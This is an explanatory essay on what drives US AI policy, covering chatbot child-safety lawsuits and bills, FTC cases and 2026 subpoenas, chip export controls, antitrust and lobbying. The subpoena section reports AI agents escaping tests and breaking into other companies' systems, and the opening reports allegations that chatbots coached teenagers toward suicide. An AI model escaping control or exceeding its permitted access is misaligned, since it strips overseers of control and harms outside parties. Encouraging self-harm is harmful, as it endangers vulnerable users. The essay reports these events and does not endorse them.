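In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning and carrying out his suicide (Fortune, 2025). Juliana, a Colorado girl, started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, appears in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an investigation of how companies seek exemptions from state chatbot rules.

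On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit children's use of them. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the recipients as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the commission also asked what the companies told parents about the risks and whether they obeyed the federal children's privacy law.

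The FTC issued these orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The resulting report can take years, but the commission can use what it learns to open an investigation or help an existing one (Claims Journal, 2025). The commission had been investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law since 2023.

Mintz reports that the commissioners' vote was unanimous. Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March, so no Democrats voted, and the result is weak evidence of agreement between the parties. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reports that the chair, Andrew Ferguson, wanted to look at how chatbots affect children but also to keep the country ahead in AI.

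Five days later, Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Raine described a "homework helper" that became a confidant and then a "suicide coach". A Texas mother, testifying anonymously, said that Character.AI had tried to force her into private arbitration and limit its liability to $100.

Their testimony can't have caused the FTC inquiry, which came first, but it more plausibly contributed to the bills that followed. Before the end of the month, Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers over defective products. In October Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. But Hawley had already begun investigating Meta in August, after Reuters revealed that the company's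 internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. So he might have written a bill without the hearing, and as chair he chose its witnesses. The deaths and lawsuits seem to be the underlying cause, and the hearing seems to be one of the ways other senators learned about them.

### What became of the chatbot bills

On June 23, 2026, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Jon Husted, a Republican, proposed a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves or engaging in romantic interactions with them (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion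 chatbots*, 2026).

The House got furthest, passing the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) explains that the fast-track procedure required two thirds of those voting, or 256, so the bill had 11 votes to spare. The bill's chatbot provision would require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

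A disclosure rule is much less than the parents wanted. Character.AI already displayed a reminder above its chats that everything its characters said was made up, and Sewell Setzer used the service anyway. Such a rule might help some children, but it would have changed little in Setzer's case, which did the most to put companion chatbots on the agenda.

On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, advanced its own package of four proposals covering addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The article also reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". The committee vote on one of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, was unanimous (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). That bill would impose a "duty of care" on platforms, an obligation to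 consider children's safety when they design their products. The House version leaves the duty out.

In October lawmakers still had no agreed text, and Representative Erin Houchin hoped to add a minimum age for social media to any compromise (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026). *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported on November 17 that senators hoped to attach their measures to the annual defense bill. More than two years after Sewell Setzer's death, and over a year after the parents testified, chatbot harm had led to an inquiry, several bills and one House vote, but no statute.

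### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the commission power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

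In December 2023 the commission used these powers against the drugstore chain Rite Aid. The company's facial recognition system had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, and did so more often in Black and Asian communities. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using such systems for five years. In 2024 the commission announced five cases at once, including one against DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot as a "robot lawyer".

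Trump's appointees at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) kept bringing cases over false claims about AI products. In April 2025 they acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in a test. But in December 2025 they set aside a Biden-era order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake product reviews, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. Both administrations were willing to punish false advertising, but they disagreed more about acting against a product because of what customers might do with it.

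### The 2026 subpoenas

On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are court-enforceable subpoenas for documents or testimony. Each was more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

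The incidents included AI agents that escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems. Nobody had sold those agents to the public, and the best-known victim, Hugging Face, is a business, so such an escape is not by itself a consumer case. But if a company told customers that its safeguards worked while it knew of incidents suggesting otherwise, the commission could call the claim deceptive. That may be why the commission wanted the marketing materials as well as the incident reports.

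The subpoenas therefore rely on consumer protection law, but much of what they cover is loss of control. A researcher who classified them by statute would count them as another case of consumer harm driving policy, while one who classified them by the events they cover would attribute them at least partly to concern about loss of control.

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on July 21. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates its start to that summer. The disclosure therefore can't have prompted the investigation, though it probably influenced what the commission asked for in October.

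Ferguson's public remarks suggest another motive, concern about market power and regulatory capture. Walker reports that Ferguson accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. The requested marketing materials could therefore help show whether companies mislead the public by exaggerating the dangers of their products, as well as whether they hide those dangers.

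The choice of targets doesn't establish the FTC's motive either. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation includes METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and grew out of the Alignment Research Center. METR sells nothing to ordinary consumers. Its inclusion fits Ferguson's suspicion of people who warn about AI, but the commission might simply want its test results.

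Hostility to Anthropic is also a possible motive. The demand for testimony came on the day the company presented its share offering to investors. Curi thought the government's focus on the company appeared to confirm its warning about disproportionate scrutiny. However, OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena, and an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify.

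Ferguson was by then co-chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, which had just told AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. The White House had no new statute on rogue agents, but he ran an agency with broad powers to demand documents. An official in that position might use consumer law whatever the worry was. It makes sense to record the subpoenas' legal basis, the subject of their questions and the suspected motives separately, and to leave the motives open until the commission's internal records become available.

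### Why some harms move Congress and others don't

Lawmakers find consumer harm easier to act on than extinction risk. Three common explanations are that consumer harm has named victims, that agencies already have powers to deal with it, and that the parties seldom divide over it. The Take It Down Act fits all three, but several failed efforts also fit at least one.

| Proposal | Named victims in the debate | Support across parties | Main obstacle | Result |
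|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Berry, Mani | House 409–2 | Civil liberties objections | Law in 2025 |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Many children and their parents | Senate 91–3 in 2024 | House opposition to the duty of care | Not law |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Few | House committee 53–2 in 2022 | State laws and the right to sue | No floor vote |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Few | Mostly Democrats | Little Republican support | No committee vote |

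Named victims are not enough to make Congress pass a law. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) includes a photograph of a memorial to 50 children who died after online harm, and Congress has debated the Kids Online Safety Act since 2022. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, told a House subcommittee about it in 2021, but Congress still hasn't passed a law on police use of the technology.

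Bipartisan support isn't enough to pass a bill. The 2022 privacy bill had overwhelming support in committee, but California Democrats objected to overriding their state's law, and Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak. Claims Journal notes that even a narrower effort to extend children's privacy protections to older teenagers has failed for years. The KIDS Act met similar opposition in 2026. PYMNTS reports that 44 state attorneys general feared it would limit their power to enforce stronger laws, although its supporters described it as a minimum standard.

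Agencies' existing powers explain enforcement much better than they explain statutes. The FTC could act against Rite Aid even though Congress had passed no law on algorithmic discrimination. Opponents of a new law can cite this authority to argue that the law is unnecessary.

The cost to companies separates these cases better than the other explanations do. A platform can remove a picture on request cheaply and without redesigning anything. A duty of care could affect how a product works for every child who uses it, and a general privacy law could limit the data that funds a company's free services. Four cases suggest this pattern but can't establish it. The deepfake removal bill that senators advanced in June 2026 would be a useful further test because it would extend the removal duty to images that the person portrayed has not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary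 Committee*, 2026).

Ambrose (2026) offers a less flattering explanation for the chatbot bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, arguing that every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children and that nearly 100 state chatbot bills are the latest example. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which published the paper, receives money from technology companies. Still, legislators proposed similar limits on social media, which gives the argument some support. But a reflex alone would not explain why several chatbot bills focus on self-harm and romantic conversations, the subjects of the lawsuits.

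### Whether talk of extinction distracts Congress

In March 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague replied that talk of hypothetical future dangers drew attention away from harm that companies were already causing. Experiments have tested this claim on the public. Attention in Congress is more clearly limited, because a committee can hold only so many hearings and party leaders have little floor time to allocate.

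Bills about present harms did no better before 2023 than afterward, which suggests that concern about extinction did not crowd them out. Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and again in early 2022, and neither version got a committee vote. The privacy bill died in 2022 in a dispute about state law. All of this happened before ChatGPT appeared, when few members of Congress were talking about extinction. The Take It Down Act and the House vote on chatbots both came later, the second in a year when warnings about superintelligence were much louder.

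The number of bills is less helpful. Responsible and ethical AI was the largest category in the Harvard count, but the list used for the count favored such bills. Even a large number of bills would not rule out distraction, because leaders could have ignored them all.

The best evidence for the distraction argument comes from the autumn of 2026. Cruz's committee had sent the Kids Online Safety Act to the full Senate in August. In September, Cruz and John Thune were busy with the frontier AI talks that a researcher's warning about extinction had reportedly helped start, and the children's bill was still waiting for a vote in November. The Senate might have voted on it if its leaders had been free. But the House and Senate had disagreed about the duty of care well before September, and a Senate vote would not have ended that disagreement, just as the 91–3 vote in 2024 had not.

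Some lawmakers are concerned about both consumer harm and extinction risk. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on loss of control in September 2025 and the GUARD Act a month later. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, also signed the September 2026 letter warning Senate leaders of existential risks.

Congress has done less about the harms that most worried Gebru and her colleagues, such as discrimination, than about sexual deepfakes or child safety. Partisan disagreement explains this better than attention to extinction risk, which would have competed with all of these issues for time. In June 2024 House Republicans removed the civil rights protections from a new draft of the privacy bill, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination,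 warning that it might force AI models to produce false results. He exempted state laws on child safety from the legislation he asked his advisers to draft.

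## Rivalry with China and antitrust as separate causes

Congress has passed one AI statute in response to consumer harm. Rivalry with China has led to more binding rules, which required no new statute because the Commerce Department can restrict exports under a 2018 law. Antitrust law also gives the government strong powers, including asking a court to break up a company, but officials have seldom used them against AI firms.

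A study that counts rivalry with China and antitrust together as "competition" will exaggerate both. If a hearing has 20 passages about beating China and four about monopolies, the combined count is 24, and someone could cite all 24 as evidence that antitrust drives AI policy or that rivalry with China does.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives reasons for cutting China off from advanced chips. China's armed forces were using powerful computers to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and its government was using AI to track citizens. China also deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so an American supplier often can't tell where a chip will end up. The Bureau therefore restricted chips based on their computing power,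 regardless of who in China was buying them.

All of these reasons concern what a government might do with computers that work as intended, not an AI system that escapes control. Rivalry with China is enough to explain the rule's text, even if fear of extinction played no part.

Rivalry with China explains the October 2022 chip export controls better than it explains their timing. They came out less than eight weeks before ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, the former White House adviser, credits a small group of officials who arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. They based this on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic published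 the best-known paper on the subject in 2020.

*Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reports that two of these officials, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, told Alan Estevez, the head of the Bureau, that they were planning something big. For years the government had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in chips, but by September 2022, according to the same account, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

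### Whether safety advocates were behind the controls

Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that the controls gave "every indication" of having been directed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Matheny had founded CSET, and Buchanan had run one of its projects. According to the Washington Examiner, nearly all of CSET's money at the time came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation worried about AI risk, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also attributes the controls to believers in "compute governance", the idea of governing AI by controlling access to computing power.

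The evidence that this network influenced the controls is quite good. Buchanan says many in the group had written about the idea in 2019 and 2020, and that "the theory was worked out long before" the government acted. The people who developed the proposal then took jobs where they could carry it out, which gave them a much closer connection to the policy than a fellow in a congressional office has.

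The evidence that officials imposed the controls because they feared extinction is weak. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions", meaning that they made sense even if nobody ever built AI as capable as people. He and his colleagues had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking. As a participant defending his own policy, he would naturally choose the justification that most people accept. But even if the group privately expected extremely powerful AI, they may not have feared that it would kill everyone. An official might expect such AI to decide wars and want America to have it first.

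Buchanan's explanation of the controls also suggests a military motive. He said that a lead in computing power "buys us time", by which he meant time for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to put AI to use. He compared the danger to what happened to the British and French, who invented the tank and then saw Germany use it better. A safety researcher might use the same words to mean time to learn how to control AI.

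People who fear extinction have their own reasons to support chip controls. If Chinese developers are far behind, American ones can delay a risky model without being overtaken. An agreement to slow down is easier to reach when fewer companies are at the frontier. Advanced chips are also physical objects that only a few factories can make, so a government that learns to track them could later use that ability to limit dangerous training. Amodei has argued that denying chips to China would let democracies build AI more carefully. His company, Anthropic, also competes with Chinese developers and now employs Chhabra, who was interviewed about preserving the chip lead in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. So Anthropic's support for controls could come from fear of extinction, patriotism or commercial interest.

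Other safety advocates think the controls make things worse, because China may become less willing to sign a treaty on dangerous AI and has more reason to build its own chips, which the United States could not then track through its rules.

The Washington Examiner reports that security hawks and effective altruists make much the same public case for export controls. A small group of AI specialists would have had little chance of cutting the world's second-largest economy off from one of America's most valuable products without the hawks. The hawks would have wanted the controls even if nobody had feared extinction. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress cheered the controls and that Republicans wanted more. The specialists probably got AI chips restricted a year or two earlier than they would otherwise have been, and perhaps made the limits stricter,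 but rivalry with China was enough to keep the restrictions in place.

### The diffusion rule and why it ended

The first controls applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its products and kept selling them to China. The Bureau changed the test in October 2023, and Buchanan said he would have used the later test from the start.

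In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out what became known as the diffusion rule:

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies and partners | None |
| Small orders, such as a university's | Up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a license |
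| Trusted companies based in close allies | Up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one other country |
| Trusted companies based elsewhere, outside countries of concern | 320,000 chips over two years |
| Other buyers outside close allies | 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement |

Countries such as India, Switzerland and Poland were not among the 18. Rivalry with China does not obviously explain why the United States would ration chips to Switzerland. The White House gave two reasons that partly explain it. Chips sold to third countries could reach China, and the administration wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States.

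The rule also controlled the weights of advanced models and set security standards for storing them, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as Biden's 2023 order. Officials warned in the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that AI could help non-experts design chemical or biological weapons, and that this applied to "both state and non-state actors", a concern that goes beyond China. This is the chip rule most plausibly driven by something besides rivalry with China, but the other driver in the preamble's list of dangers is catastrophic misuse. People who fear losing control of AI may well have welcomed the security standards, because they also want model weights guarded, but a government worried about Chinese spies would want the same thing.

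The rule left out open-weight models, which anyone, including a terrorist, can download and use. Export regulations generally don't cover published information, so the omission is weak evidence of what the drafters wanted, even though it looks odd in a rule against misuse.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster. Trump was in the Gulf that week to promote large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which the rule would have capped. Commercial interest therefore explains both the decision and its timing fairly well. Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* describes the administration's planned replacement, which stressed sharing technology with "trusted U.S. partners".

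The withdrawal did not reopen the Chinese market. A separate license requirement from November 2023 still applied to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and the Bureau confirmed this in 2026 after exporters asked (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*).

### Selling chips to China again

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a license to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the existing limits. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and orders. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

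In December 2025, Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, and this time the government was to get 25%. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review each application for such sales instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

The conditions are strict on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Buyers have to screen their customers, and applicants have to list remote users from China and seven other places. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that a company may export no more than half as much computing power as it ships to American customers, so at most a third of the combined total can go to China.

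Supporters of the sales, including David Sacks, argued that they would help America compete by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology and leaving Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei with fewer customers. That argument may have persuaded some officials, but it doesn't explain the government's share of the revenue. A commercial bargain explains it much better, since paying a fee doesn't make a chip any less useful to an army.

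Trade talks probably mattered as well. The Wire China reports that China responded to the American controls by restricting its exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which American manufacturers need. In November 2025, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States suspended a new rule for a year that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Officials who gave up that rule in trade talks might also have been willing to relax other export controls.

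Concern about extinction risk did not prevail here. Anthropic opposed the H200 sales, and in January 2026 Amodei compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Many China hawks in Congress opposed them too. Nvidia had lobbied against a Senate proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers first, and Congress dropped it from the annual defense bill the same month that Trump approved the sales. If the safety movement and the China hawks together could not stop the sales, neither had as much control over chip policy as its critics suggest.

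### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in Malaysia, and American law long allowed this. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

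The November 2026 rule largely closes the gap. Suppliers now need a license for any data center worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt from the limit on remote access.

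That threshold is low. An H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so a data center would reach the limit with roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of their top speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, those chips would need this long to train a model large enough for Biden's old reporting duty:

10²⁶ / (760 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

The rule's low threshold makes more sense as a way to deny a rival computing power for all kinds of AI work, including running existing models. A rule meant only to stop anyone from training a dangerous new model could have set a much higher threshold, and would have had no reason to exempt American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a simpler reason, that Chinese companies should not be able to get around the existing limits on buying chips, and neither explanation depends on concern about extinction risk.

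A scandal, rather than rivalry, may still explain the rule's timing. The week before, Huang had resigned from Nvidia over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia's chips to China. (Nvidia's board reinstated him a week after the rule came out.) *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the House had passed a bill on remote access in January, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were finishing a rule they had been working on for some time. The same article suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal probably sped up a rule that already existed in some form.

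It may also have changed who was in charge. According to the Bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Perhaps the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department with chip policy, but the public record does not show why the other agencies took over.

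### The AI Action Plan

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, is the fullest official statement of the race argument. It begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. It recommends more than 90 federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, more data centers and power plants, and international diplomacy and security.

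The plan uses the race to justify both removing restrictions and adding them. It tells agencies to look for regulations that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal money. It calls for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and for ways to check where advanced chips are. It also calls for American companies to sell complete packages of chips, models and software to friendly countries, so that those countries don't buy Chinese ones.

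Some of the plan's recommendations would please people who fear extinction. One section calls for research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a particular output), control and robustness, on the grounds that the armed forces can't rely on systems they don't understand. The plan also recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks and require laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Safety advocates had asked for all of these measures, but the plan does not discuss human extinction, and rivalry with China or worry about misuse could also have produced them.

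### The same argument for opposite policies

At a House China committee hearing in June 2025, a month before the plan came out, Mark Beall distinguished a race with China from a race to superintelligence. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* shows that people at the hearing drew different conclusions from the race with China. Representative Dusty Johnson suggested that "safety and speed are conflicting values". Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, feared that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" worrying, while nobody in China was having the same debate. Beall and Jack Clark of Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if an accident happened before Congress had passed any rules, Congress might respond with much harsher ones, as Beall said the country had done with nuclear power.

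By then the race had become a reason for almost anything.

| Policy | How it was supposed to help against China |
|---|---|
| Refuse to sell advanced chips | China's army and AI companies progress more slowly |
| Sell advanced chips | Chinese developers stay dependent on American technology |
| Override state AI laws | American companies avoid the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules |
| Pass a federal safety law | An accident is less likely to set off a crackdown that stalls American AI |
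| Leave models unregulated | American companies release new models sooner |

The R Street Institute argues for overriding state laws, warning that they could make it harder for American firms to keep up with China. In announcing the May 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz likewise promised to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". Two years earlier, senators at a hearing on how to regulate AI worried about China, but few treated it as a reason not to regulate.

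Officials can cite rivalry with China to justify either allowing chip sales or banning them, so the argument is poor evidence of what caused any particular decision. Explaining a decision requires looking at what changed since the previous one, such as a trip to the Gulf, a meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, a dispute over rare earths, or a scandal.

Rivalry with China is the main reason that chip controls exist. If China were an ally, the United States would almost certainly not have restricted chip exports to it in 2022, and there would have been no controls to loosen in 2025 or tighten in 2026. But rivalry is a much weaker explanation of how strict the controls have been in any given month.

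### The antitrust inquiries

The government was worried about companies' market power in AI before Biden's 2023 order, which encouraged the FTC to use its existing powers to keep AI markets competitive. In January 2024, the FTC began a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, ordering Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It later used the same power to study chatbots and children.

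The concern was that a large cloud company could get most of the benefits of buying an AI developer without a merger that the government could review. The staff report, published on January 17, 2025, found that the cloud companies had gained shares of their partners' revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that other developers might struggle to get computing power and engineers, that the cloud companies' partners might find it costly to switch to another provider, and that the cloud companies might learn technical secrets that their competitors could not.

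The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chair days later, agreed with only part of it. He wanted the FTC to watch the dominant technology companies closely, but warned that rushing to regulate AI could drive its development to hostile countries. He was already treating rivalry with China as a reason for restraint in antitrust.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power four days after the FTC's report came out. OpenAI's need for more data centers than Microsoft wanted to build is a better explanation than the report, because OpenAI announced a huge building project with other partners the same day Microsoft gave up the right.

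In June 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC had also divided responsibility for investigating the largest AI companies, with the department taking Nvidia and the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI. Such agreements decide only which agency may investigate, though news reports often treated this one as the start of a crackdown. In December 2024 the department let Nvidia buy Run:ai, which makes software for managing chips. Late that year the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud services and software licenses as well as AI. Ferguson continued it, and by February 2026 the commission was demanding information from Microsoft's competitors. As of early December 2026, neither agency seems to have filed an antitrust case over AI against Nvidia, Microsoft or OpenAI.

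The AI Action Plan, by contrast, called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan did not single out antitrust, and the Microsoft investigation continued. In January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC would look at deals in which a large company, instead of buying a startup, hires its leaders and licenses its technology. Nvidia had just made such a deal, worth about $20 billion, with the chip designer Groq.

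### Where antitrust did change something

The clearest antitrust result came from a case that began before the AI boom. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020 for illegally protecting its search monopoly, and won in 2024. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Without the case, no federal rule would have stopped Google from paying phone makers to carry only its own AI app.

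Even there, the government retreated on AI. The department had first asked the court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including billions of dollars of Anthropic shares. Anthropic objected that losing Google's money would help its larger competitors. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, saying it might have unintended consequences for a changing industry. Google had also been telling officials that breaking it up would damage national security. Nobody has shown that this persuaded them, and the department kept asking for the sale of Google's Chrome browser, which the judge refused to order.

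Antitrust has therefore changed one binding decision about an AI product. There is no sign that it shaped the chip rules or Trump's order on reviewing models, and it explains only a few of the tasks in Biden's order. It may have contributed to the FTC's subpoenas of October 2026, since Ferguson has accused AI companies of wanting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, but a count of antitrust actions would not include those subpoenas.

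### Whether safety licensing would protect the largest firms

A respectable argument supports Ferguson's accusation. Gary Marcus, who supported licensing, warned senators in May 2023 that badly designed rules could burden small companies so much that only large ones survived. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, went further and said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

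The argument is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a license requires $10 million a year in tests, audits and legal advice. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The large company can absorb the cost, but the small one may have to sell itself or give up. Open-source developers face a further difficulty because they can't promise to monitor or withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded. Regulators may also rely on the largest companies for advice on what to test, much as the White House showed selected companies a draft of its secret review framework.

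Supporters of licensing reply that the rules can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, sets revenue and spending thresholds for its heaviest duties, so the company earning $20 million would pay nothing for them. Training a frontier model already costs so much that a $10 million license would add little to the barrier to entry. Exemptions answer the cost objection fairly well, as long as legislators don't later lower the thresholds, but they do less to limit the largest companies' influence over the tests.

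The argument about licensing also depends on how much competition would exist without it. If a few companies already dominate because only they can afford the chips, leaving them unregulated won't produce more competitors. Someone worried about monopoly could want both strict safety rules for the largest developers and antitrust action against them. But the two policies can conflict. If the leading laboratories agreed to delay a dangerous model, antitrust lawyers might see an illegal agreement to limit supply. A law requiring the delay would avoid that problem, so companies that want to slow down together have a reason to ask for regulation even if they don't want to shut out smaller rivals.

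## Company lobbying and the attempt to override state AI laws

Companies that want a federal rule, or want to stop one, usually pay lobbyists to talk to officials. The law requires lobbyists to report some of this work, but the reports omit a good deal, and people often mistake them for a measure of power.

### How to read a lobbying report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires an organization with its own lobbyists to register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500. Someone counts as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once for a client and lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for that client. Registered organizations and firms report to Congress every quarter.

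A company's reported lobbying total includes what it pays outside firms. Those firms report the same money as income, so adding the two sets of reports together counts it twice.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June shows what the form requires. The filer estimates its spending in good faith to the nearest $10,000 and lists subjects, bills, the parts of government it contacted, and its lobbyists. It also chooses one of three accounting methods, two of which use definitions of lobbying from tax law, so two companies' totals may not measure quite the same thing.

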